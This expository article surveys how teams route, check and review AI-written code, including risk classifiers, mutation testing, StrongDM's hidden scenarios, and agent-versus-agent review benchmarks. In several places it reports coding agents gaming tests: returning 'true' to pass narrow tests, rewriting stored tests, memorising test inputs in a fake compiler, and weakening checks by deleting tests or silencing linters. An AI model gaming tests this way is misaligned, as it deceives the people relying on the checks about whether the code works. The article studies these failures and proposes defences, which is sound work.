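It is less clear whether it prevented anything. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that they measured comments and model scores rather than incidents. The fall in risk scores is especially hard to interpret because the model's input includes the author's test plan as well as the code, and Meta advises authors on its review page to expand a thin test plan if their change is risky. An author might therefore lower the score by writing a longer test plan without changing the code.

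Engineers also complained that the program often picked an unsuitable reviewer. It was originally built to speed up review, so it predicted who was likely to respond. Paraspatki and colleagues built a new version that gave more weight to people who had recently worked on the same files or discussed changes with the same author. They tested it on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5 percent. The recommended reviewers wrote 9.9 percent more comments and approved 7.8 percent more changes. The share of changes abandoned and the final risk scores did not differ measurably, so the experiment cannot confirm that better-matched reviewers caught more faults.

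Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the reading time instead. Their tool highlights the two blocks of a change that received the most attention from the model when it produced the score. In changes that had caused outages, these blocks covered the faulty lines 53.85 percent of the time and made up 26.28 percent of the changed lines. Someone who read only the highlights would see about twice as many faults per minute of reading as someone who read everything, but would miss nearly half the faults, so a dangerous change still needs a full reading.

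### Routing by written criteria

A smaller company has fewer incidents from which to train a model. Several have given a general-purpose language model written criteria for risk instead.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used to assign reviewers by file path. A safe edit across 50 files therefore needed the same review as a three-line change to critical code, as Zakariasson (2026) explains in *Agentic codeowners*. The prompt in Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers* defines five levels of risk. The agent approves very-low-risk changes, such as corrections to documentation, and most low-risk ones. It assigns up to two reviewers to medium-risk changes and looks for experts for the two highest levels. If the author's later additions raise the risk of an approved pull request, the agent must withdraw its approval. It must also ignore claims about risk in the pull request, since an author could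 write that the change is harmless and needs no review.

The two-second timeout fits two of Cursor's levels. It is a narrow change to server code, which suggests low risk and approval by the agent. It also affects the checkout, which every customer uses, and that suggests medium risk. Under the prompt, the agent should lean towards requiring review in unclear cases, but it has to recognise that the case is unclear.

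Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes the commercial version, in which customers can set their own limits. They choose the highest level that the agent may approve and can add policy files for particular folders. A pull request that edits a policy file cannot loosen the rules for itself, because the agent applies the old version. The agent can also consider findings from Cursor's bug and security reviewers, but it decides without a reviewer's findings if that reviewer has skipped the latest version of the change or not yet started on it.

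Rewind, a company that backs up business data, leaves less of the decision to a model. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) describes specialised agents that look for problems and an ordinary program that turns their findings into a verdict. Changes to authentication, encryption or the approval rules need a person, whatever the agents find. Because the final step follows fixed rules, Rewind can explain to an auditor why the system approved a change. A person must also merge any change that an agent wrote.

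Rewind's system classified about 40 percent of pull requests as fit for approval without human review in its first two weeks, one of which was a trial in which its verdicts had no effect. North notes that many of these pull requests were one-line updates to the version number of an internal library. When people also reviewed changes the system had approved, they agreed with it about 99 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people approve most changes anyway and could see the system's verdict.

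North argues that the size of a change is almost useless for predicting its risk. Twelve lines that add an index to a database table with 50 million rows can lock the table and stop the service, while a 3,000-line file regenerated by a program may be harmless. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, found some support for this at Amazon Prime Video, where code complexity predicted risky changes much better than the number of lines added or deleted.

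Intercom, which sells customer-service software, does use size. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, its agent does not approve large changes, partly because small ones are easier to undo. Rewind's approach is more similar than it seems, because its agents also do not attempt to review changes above about 10,000 lines. Size mostly affects how long a change takes to read and how hard it is to reverse, so a team that treats short changes as safe will miss risky ones like the twelve-line index.

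Intercom's agent approves over 19 percent of pull requests with no human reviewer. The company also reports that engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code, against 5.39 percent of human-written ones. The revert rates compare AI and human authors rather than reviewers. They also have the same weakness as RADAR's figures, because people may have kept the harder work for themselves.

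Any of these systems can label a dangerous change as safe, so Kamalı and colleagues recommend a separate check on the routing decisions. Vercel's policy requires a person to review every security change, but its classifier marked only 92 percent of them as high-risk. The other 8 percent could merge without human review unless they touched files that a separate rule protects. The classifier also defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of danger in the changed lines, which is the opposite of Cursor's instruction. This default is poor for catching omissions, such as a missing permission check, because they leave no evidence in the diff.

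Vercel has some evidence that sorting helps people with the changes they still read. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2 percent of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3 percent. There was no comparison group, so other causes are possible. Reviewers still approved about 12 percent of high-risk changes with hardly any scrutiny, the same share as before. The only rollback involving an incident followed a change that the classifier had marked high-risk and a person had approved.

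### Predicted effort is not predicted harm

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much work a pull request would cause its reviewers. They counted the reviews and comments on 33,707 agent pull requests from GitHub and labelled the top fifth as high-effort. They then trained a model to recognise these from facts available at submission, such as the number of lines and the types of file. Given one high-effort pull request and one other, the model ranked the high-effort one higher 96 percent of the time. The fifth that it ranked highest contained 69 percent of the high-effort ones. On projects left out of training, the 96 percent fell to about 83, so the model had probably learned, in part, which projects discuss changes at length.

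Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, were less successful with data from the same collection. Their models explained 20 percent of the variation in the number of comments and 12 percent of the variation in time to merge. Their task was harder, since it is easier to predict whether a pull request will be among those that take the most effort to review than to predict how many comments it will get. Time to merge also depends on factors outside the code, such as whether the right reviewer is on holiday. Their models predicted acceptance with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.958, but always guessing "merged" scored 0.957. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such predictions only as advice to maintainers.

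An accurate effort prediction would help with the reading rule by estimating reading time, but it does not estimate harm, and the data behind it can make neglected changes look easy. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* reports that, in a later version of the collection, 79.27 percent of agents' pull requests merged without an outside comment. As with Duma and colleagues' counts, the data do not show how many of these a person read. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan. This could save maintainers a lot of time, but it would not catch North's twelve-line index.

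## What automated checks can and cannot verify

A change that skips human review still has to pass the automated checks, so a team that reads less code depends more on what those checks can detect. They range from type checks, which often finish in seconds, to formal proofs, which can take longer to write than the program. Each check compares the code with a written rule or expectation, so none of them can verify that the rule or expectation is right.

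### Type checks, linters and dependency rules

A type check compares code with the types programmers have declared, so a pass rules out mismatches only where types are declared. It would not catch a wrong unit in the shop's timeout. The shop calls the courier through Requests, a Python package that takes timeouts in seconds. An agent that assumed milliseconds might write 2000 instead of 2, and the type check would accept either number. With 2000, the checkout could wait 33 minutes for an answer.

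A linter compares the code with a list of suspicious patterns. Bandit, a security linter for Python, has a rule against calling Requests without a timeout, so it would have caught the original fault. A pass means only that the linter found none of the listed patterns, so a timeout of 2000 would pass this check too.

Dependency rules specify which parts of a program may use which others. A shop might allow only its payment code to contact the card company. A tool checks the imports, the statements by which one file uses another, and rejects any the rules forbid. An OpenAI team with a million lines of agent-written code enforces such rules with its own linters. Code that passes follows the permitted structure, but the payment code may still charge the wrong amount. The tool also misses dependencies that involve no import, such as when two parts write to the same database table.

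### Tests with chosen and random inputs

A unit test runs a small piece of the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. An end-to-end test runs the whole product as a customer would, for example by placing an order in a test copy of an online shop. It can catch failures that occur only when parts of the program run together, but it is slower and more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a bad connection. Both kinds of test check only the situations that someone thought to try.

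The checkout passes the test with the fake courier server that never responds. That test doesn't cover a server that sends its reply slowly. Requests restarts its timeout whenever data arrives, so a reply sent one byte per second could keep the checkout waiting for minutes.

Property-based testing might find the fault. The programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, such as "the checkout stops waiting within three seconds, whatever the courier's server does". A tool then generates random cases and simplifies any that break the rule, so that the cause is easier to see. Here it would find the fault only if the programmer had told it to generate replies that arrive in pieces. Testing can also miss rare faults by chance. If one generated case in 1,000 triggers a fault, a run of 100 cases has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and it takes about 3,000 cases to reach 95 percent.

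### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the change. The tool then restores the program and makes the next change.

Suppose the tool plants 100 faults in the shop's delivery code and the tests catch 70. One of the missed faults changes the rule for free delivery from "$50 or more" to "more than $50". The tests miss it because they only try orders of $20 and $80, which get the same result under both rules. A test with an order of exactly $50 would catch it. The list of missed faults is often more useful than the percentage, because it shows where tests are missing.

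Some of the other 29 faults may be impossible to catch. If the tool changes "more than zero items in the basket" to "any number of items except zero", the program behaves as before, because a basket cannot hold a negative number of items. If 10 of the planted faults are harmless in this way, the tests caught 70 of the 90 real ones, or 78 percent. The 100 faults are also a sample. If the tool picked them at random from thousands of possible ones, another 100 could easily give a score of 62 or 78.

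Catching 70 percent of the planted faults shows that the tests check results. Coverage, the more common measure, is the share of lines that the tests run. A test that runs every line but checks nothing would score 100 percent on coverage, yet it would catch only the planted faults that crash the program.

But the score doesn't mean that the tests would catch 70 percent of real bugs. Planted faults are small changes to existing code, while real bugs also include missing steps, such as a permission check that nobody wrote. It also doesn't mean that the code is 70 percent correct, because the method treats the program's current behaviour as right. Suppose the shop's owner wanted free delivery only above $50, but the agent misunderstood and wrote code that also gives it at exactly $50. A test that expects free delivery at exactly $50 would then "catch" the planted fault, even though the planted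 version is what the owner asked for.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a mathematical specification and a proof that the code meets it, and a program checks each step of the proof. For example, a proof that a checkout always stops waiting for a reply within three seconds would cover slow replies even if nobody had thought of that case.

The proof would still depend on assumptions about Requests, the operating system and the server's clock, and it would not show that three seconds is a sensible limit. Proof works best for short, exact requirements, as in encryption or a rule that no customer may see another's orders. It helps little with a request such as "make the checkout less confusing", which nobody can yet state mathematically.

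### When one agent writes the code and the tests

A coding agent usually writes tests along with its code. If it has misread the request, the tests may contain the same misreading and pass anyway. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept the incorrect ones. Tests the models generated after the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests generated before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

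Both percentages are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to find. Most of the models were also small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest agents may do better. The comparison still suggests that a team should have the tests written first, from the request alone. Faulty code then can't influence the tests, but a model that misreads an ambiguous request once can easily misread it again.

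Larger models also have trouble turning written specifications into checks. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on building checks from specifications for 291 tasks. Their checks missed a violation on 18 to 35 percent of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 percent. The best agents avoided both errors on only 63 percent. A team that counted only the faults caught would not notice the false alarms.

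Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, run an agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. This takes little effort and catches tests that pass whatever the code does. But a test that repeats the agent's misreading of the task will usually fail on the old code too, so this check won't catch it.

Giving an agent good tests written by someone else can lead it to build something that meets the tests instead of the software it was asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents were asked to build a library (code that other programs can use). When they could run the tests while working, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library.

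### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

Since July 2025, a three-person team at the software company StrongDM has worked under rules that forbid people to write or review code. The team's product helps manage who has access to which of a company's online services, so a mistake could create a security hole. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), written by a co-founder of the team, describes how the team came to distrust ordinary tests. Its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that simply returned "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite any test stored in the codebase to match its code.

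The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase. For example, a scenario might require that a new salesperson can open the sales team's documents by the end of the first morning but cannot open the payroll. The agent that writes the code doesn't see the scenario. After the software runs, a language model judges whether the result would satisfy the user.

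StrongDM uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a serious failure. With 40 scenarios and 25 runs of each, a scenario that fails every time lowers satisfaction by only 2.5 points. A score of 97.5 percent could mean that occasional failures are spread across many scenarios, or that 39 scenarios always pass and salespeople can never open a document. The team would have to check each scenario's results to know which.

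StrongDM had agents build imitations of Slack, Google Drive and four other services that its product connects to, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The imitations have no usage limits, and the team can use them to test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, says the agents worked from the services' public documentation and had to make each imitation fully compatible with popular software written for the real service. If Slack behaves differently from its documentation in some way that this software never encounters, a scenario could pass on the imitation and fail for a customer.

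Experiments support hiding some of the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small data-reading program to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting records into groups and joining two tables, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification already required everything the hidden tests checked.

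Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the code satisfies the tests without meeting the user's real goal. The memorising compiler clearly qualifies, but an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits a lack of skill as well as it fits cheating. Either way, a team that relies on the visible tests is misled.

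*AgentSWE* (2026) found an even larger drop when coding agents had to build other agents. Eleven of the agents they built scored at least 90 on the cases the builders could see but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. Of the hidden runs that the researchers traced, 58 percent failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. But one program passed all the validity checks even though it left four of the five required kinds of output empty.

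Hidden scenarios lose some of their value when agents are repeatedly tested against them. Zhao and colleagues never showed their agents the hidden results, but StrongDM's agents keep working until the software does well on the scenarios, so they probably get some information about what failed. Over many rounds, they could fit the code to those scenarios without ever reading them. Keeping a few scenarios in reserve for a final check would reduce this risk.

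Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that no human reviewed StrongDM's code, wrote the test that validated it or built the imitation services. If agents write the scenarios, hiding them from the coding agent stops it from copying the answers, but both agents may still misread a sentence of the specification in the same way. A person who writes or reads the scenarios can correct that misreading without reading any code.

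McCarthy gives no defect figures, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable the product is. He also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares the scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. But he finds the method much less interesting if it costs an extra $20,000 a month per engineer.

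### Code that passes but should not be merged

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether models have solved 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them.

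The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and they would have accepted only 68 percent of those, so METR treats 68 percent as the best achievable result. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

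The exact figure is out of date because the models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out between mid-2024 and September 2025. The models also had one attempt each, while human contributors can usually revise their work after comments. METR says better instructions might remove many of the problems. But it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI changes to meet.

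FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has results for newer models. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the original tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They decided which faults would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any such fault scores zero, and the others earn points for qualities such as readable code. The graders run tests and check whether a change touches files it should have left alone, and a language model judges the style.

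One task required a single new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge.

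In June, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. These are its top four results, with the same models' scores on the previous version:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lower on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
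| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

The share of mergeable solutions may be higher than these average scores, because a solution that meets every merge requirement but has untidy code gets less than full marks. At least 45.5 percent of Opus 5.5's solutions must therefore have met all the requirements. The tasks are also deliberately hard, and a team whose agents mostly update documentation will see far fewer failures.

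Version 2.0 puts more weight on what the request implies but doesn't state. If the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. A test written from the request alone would probably miss the second instance.

Human approval is also an imperfect standard. In 80 percent of the new tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project actually merged, and Cognition says its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. In one audit, an agent found a security hole.

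### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. The tests in SWE-bench came from real pull requests, and OpenAI points out that developers wrote them to check one specific change. Another correct solution may fail because it words an error message differently. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve and found tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

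METR's maintainers found this problem in only 1 of 27 tasks. Some difference from OpenAI's result is expected, because OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures. METR's sample was also small.

An agent whose correct code fails an overly strict test can make the code worse to pass it, or it can change the test. Changing the test is sometimes right, which makes it difficult to protect tests from the agents that have to pass them.

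### Who may change the checks

An agent that cannot make its code pass a check may get the same passing result by weakening the check. It could delete the failing test, raise the time limit for the checkout from two seconds to 30, or turn off a linter rule. If no person reads the change, the weaker check applies to every later change.

A practical rule would let agents add tests freely and require a person's approval only when they alter or delete existing ones. Requiring approval for every test edit would put most changes back in the review queue, because new features need new tests. The team can also run the old tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit. In Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode, the grader similarly inserts its own test files after the agent has finished.

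Some companies already protect the rules that decide what may merge. Rewind requires a person to review any change to its approval rules, and Cursor's agent checks a pull request against the policy that was in force before it. StrongDM keeps many of its scenarios out of the codebase.

The instructions that start the checks need protection as well. On GitHub these are called workflows, and someone who can edit one may be able to skip a test or read the passwords it uses. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September GitHub introduced controls that separate permission to write code from permission to run workflows. An administrator can therefore let an agent write code without letting it start every workflow. *Agent Baseline Publishes Security Reference Architecture for Software Factories* (Gooding, 2026) describes a design with the same aim,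 in which four security boundaries operate outside the agent and so still apply if it ignores its instructions.

Even when some files are locked, an agent can silence warnings from many linters by adding a comment beside the relevant line, because that comment goes in the ordinary code the agent has to edit. A team that relies on its linters therefore needs another check that finds new comments that silence warnings and sends them to a person.

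## Agents that review other agents' code

An agent reviewer can look for faults that no fixed rule describes. For example, the type check and the linter both accept a timeout of 2000 for the shop's checkout, but an agent reviewer that recognizes the timeout is in seconds can flag it. However, it can also be wrong, and it may overlook the same things as the agent that wrote the code.

Agents already review agent-written code on a large scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examined 2.8 million agent pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found 248,641 with at least one review by an agent. On 208,145 of these, the same product had both written and reviewed the code. Copilot alone accounts for 166,442. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count relies on signatures that some agents don't leave. One product can run several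 models and two products can share one, so the same-product count doesn't measure how often the same model wrote and reviewed the code.

### From trigger to reply

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described the code reviewers they use internally and offer to customers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* presents a team of agents. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its Codex model specifically to review code.

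Anthropic says its Code Review tool can start when a pull request opens, each time the author uploads a new version, or only when someone asks. OpenAI's engineers often run the Codex reviewer by typing a command before they submit their code.

The reviewer then gathers context. Giving the model only the diff is fastest, but the diff doesn't show how the rest of the program depends on the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. For the timeout change, reading the whole project would show whether another part of the checkout retries the same call. Anthropic reports that its reviewer found an older fault next to the code under review in TrueNAS, a storage program. The fault silently erased a store of encryption keys on every sync.

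Code Review runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. At the shop, one might look for security holes, another for logic errors and a third for code that relied on the old behaviour. It assigns more agents to large or complex changes and reviews trivial ones lightly.

At this point each finding is only a suspicion, so a second pass tries to confirm it by checking how the code actually behaves. It could confirm the 2000-second timeout by running the checkout against a fake courier server and watching it wait. But if the timeout is two seconds and the courier often needs three, the project may contain no evidence that the courier is that slow, and the second pass might discard a correct finding.

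The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Teams can also build this part themselves. In OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, the model returns its findings in a fixed format and an ordinary program turns them into comments. Anthropic's Code Review leaves approval to a person, while the agent reviewer in Meta's RADAR helps decide which changes are merged.

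Finally, the author changes the code or explains why a comment is wrong. An authoring agent can do this within minutes, and its new version can trigger another review. One OpenAI team repeats this loop until the agent reviewers raise no more objections.

The performance figures for both products come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reports that 54 percent of its own pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16 percent. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Code Review finds something in 84 percent of changes over 1,000 lines and 31 percent of those under 50. Engineers mark less than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect, but more may be wrong, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the Codex reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues.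 The share of comments that are correct could be higher or lower, since an author may postpone a valid fix or follow a mistaken comment. Neither the findings engineers mark as incorrect nor the changes authors make show how many faults the reviewer missed.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right. Recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. Suppose that a month of pull requests at the shop contains 100 faults, and the team can run its agent reviewer on either of two settings:

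| | Cautious | Talkative |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 60 | 200 |
| Real faults found | 45 | 70 |
| False alarms | 15 | 130 |
| Precision | 75% | 35% |
| Recall | 45% | 70% |

The talkative setting finds 25 more faults but posts 140 more comments. If a developer needs ten minutes to check each comment, the extra ones take more than 23 hours, or 56 minutes per additional fault, compared with about 13 minutes per fault on the cautious setting. Developers who keep finding wrong comments may also stop reading the good ones. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall because people bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing.

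They express the trade-off as a formula for the value of posting a finding. If p is the chance that the finding is correct, the value is:

p × saving − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

It is therefore worth posting a finding when p is greater than:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (saving + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment costs the shop $20, a false alarm costs another $10 in lost trust, and a fault that reaches customers costs $200. If a person will read the code anyway and would catch half of such faults, a correct comment saves only $100 on average, so the agent should post findings that are at least 27 percent likely to be correct. If nobody else will read the code, a correct comment saves the full $200 and the threshold falls to 14 percent. If the authoring agent also does the checking, for $2, the threshold falls to about 6 percent.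 The extra comments on the talkative setting are correct 18 percent of the time, so the shop should keep them only when no person will review the code.

OpenAI similarly distinguishes between the automated checks it uses to train coding models and the reviewers that comment on developers' code. During training, no developer has to read each objection, and Trębacz and colleagues want the checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive. They warn against using the same checker for both jobs. A team that stops reading code may therefore be using a reviewer still tuned for a busy person who reads its comments.

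False alarms do harm even when no person sees them, because the agent that wrote the code may change correct code in response. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse.

Existing tools differ widely in how they balance finding problems against avoiding false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), by the makers of a competing tool, compared several on one benchmark. With two of the models tested, Claude Code found 23 to 29 percent of the listed problems, but only 7 to 8 percent of its comments matched a problem on the list. Codex found 5 percent of the problems, and 28 percent of its comments matched. The makers' own tool found 12 to 20 percent, and 25 to 38 percent of its comments matched. The true share of valid comments may be higher for every tool, because the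 benchmark counts a valid comment as wrong if the problem isn't on its list.

### How many bugs agent reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. In a "lights-off" factory, agents write and review the code with little or no human supervision. Of the 1,000 public test cases, half contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before merge, and half contain one that people discovered only after merge and the researchers traced back to the pull request that introduced it. Each agent could explore the whole project, but nobody told it that there was a bug. It wrote a ranked list of findings, and a panel of three language models judged whether any of the first five identified the bug.

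Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught before merge and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Overall, it found 71.9 percent, at about $3 a review. Claude Opus 4.6, included to represent the state of the art five months earlier, found 47.7 percent.

These results allow a rough estimate of what a team loses when it drops the human reviewer. Of every 100 bugs in the benchmark, people had caught 50 before merge. Opus 5 alone catches about 72, and the two together catch 82, so dropping the human reviewer lets through about 28 bugs instead of 18. The exact numbers depend on the researchers' decision to split the benchmark evenly between bugs that human reviewers caught and bugs they missed. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

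Results were worse on 800 further cases from two very large private codebases at one company. Yang and colleagues report a drop of up to 25.5 percent, probably meaning percentage points. Only 22.8 percent of the private bugs were visible in the diff alone, against 46.1 percent of the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models had also never seen the private code in training but may have seen some of the public code.

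Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. Across all ten models, running code made up about 8 percent of the agents' steps. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was meant to do. An agent that writes code usually writes the comment and description too, so anything it confidently misunderstands can also mislead the reviewer.

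The agents may have identified some of the missed bugs as possible problems but left them out of their reviews, because the default prompt asks only for important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a fuller list, still ranked by severity, its score rose by 5.3 points at a similar cost. Opus 5, which already listed about six findings per review, hardly improved. The benchmark does not measure precision, so it doesn't show how many of those six were worth reading.

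*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 174 known faults from 11 Python projects. The best found only about a third, compared with Opus 5's 64.2 percent in Yang and colleagues' study. Most of the difference is probably because *CR-Bench-v2* tested older models. The two benchmarks seem about equally hard, since GPT-5-mini found 33.7 percent of the faults in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4 percent of Yang and colleagues' post-merge bugs.

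Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Their judges rated 78.0 percent of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known faults. A company that asked its developers whether the comments were helpful could therefore get positive answers about a reviewer that misses most faults. OpenAI reports that over 80 percent of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive, but that figure also doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses.

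Both groups advise against leaving merge decisions entirely to agents. Yang and colleagues make an exception for narrow changes with little at stake.

### Agent review in public projects

Studies of real projects cannot measure recall in the same way, because nobody knows how many faults the pull requests contained. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) instead compared merge rates for agent pull requests on GitHub that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.20 percent of the 281 pull requests that only agents had commented on and 68.37 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

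Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noisy comments. They counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords that suggest a substantial problem, such as a crash or a security hole. By this measure, no more than 30 percent of the comments were useful in 59 of the 98 agent-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging. But they did not apply the measure to the merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. A maintainer with no interest in a change may also never comment on it, leaving an agent as the only reviewer of a pull request that was unlikely to merge anyway. The merge rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents' comments were right.

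Zhong, Noei and colleagues, who had earlier compared human and agent comments, published a much larger study of speed and quality in July 2026. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests, from before AI review to the arrival of agent reviewers. The time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted agent reviewers rapidly, and from 8.5 to 6.0 days in projects that adopted AI review gradually. It did not change significantly in projects that had used simpler AI reviewers heavily before agents arrived.

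Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in quality, though they measured the review process rather than counting bugs. They looked for six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Reviews by people alone usually had fewer of these signs. Most of the difference came from the repeated reviewer, which appeared in 16 percent of human-only reviews and an average of 53 percent of those involving agents. An agent that reviews every pull request will always show this sign, so the result does not show that agents miss more faults. But when one agent reviews everything, any fault it regularly overlooks can get through in every part of the program.

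### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing the same fault, both miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they miss exactly the same faults, 20 percent still get through because the second review catches nothing new.

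Most pairs fall in between, because some faults are hard for every reviewer. Suppose that 15 of 100 faults depend on facts outside the codebase, such as the courier's usual response time, and every agent misses them. Each agent also misses 5 of the other 85 at random. Two agents will then both miss about 15.3 faults on average, and even ten agents will all miss at least 15. A person who knows the courier could catch some of those 15, and so might an agent with access to the response times.

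In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared pairs of reviews using 150 errors planted in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. With those scores, they would both have missed about 54 errors if their misses were independent, and 86 if their misses overlapped as much as possible. The actual figure was about a third of the way from the first to the second.

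The benefit may come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. When Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the difference was not statistically significant. The program that matched findings to the planted errors may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it used mostly Korean keywords and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English. On code alone, a fresh Claude session had the best combined score for precision and recall.

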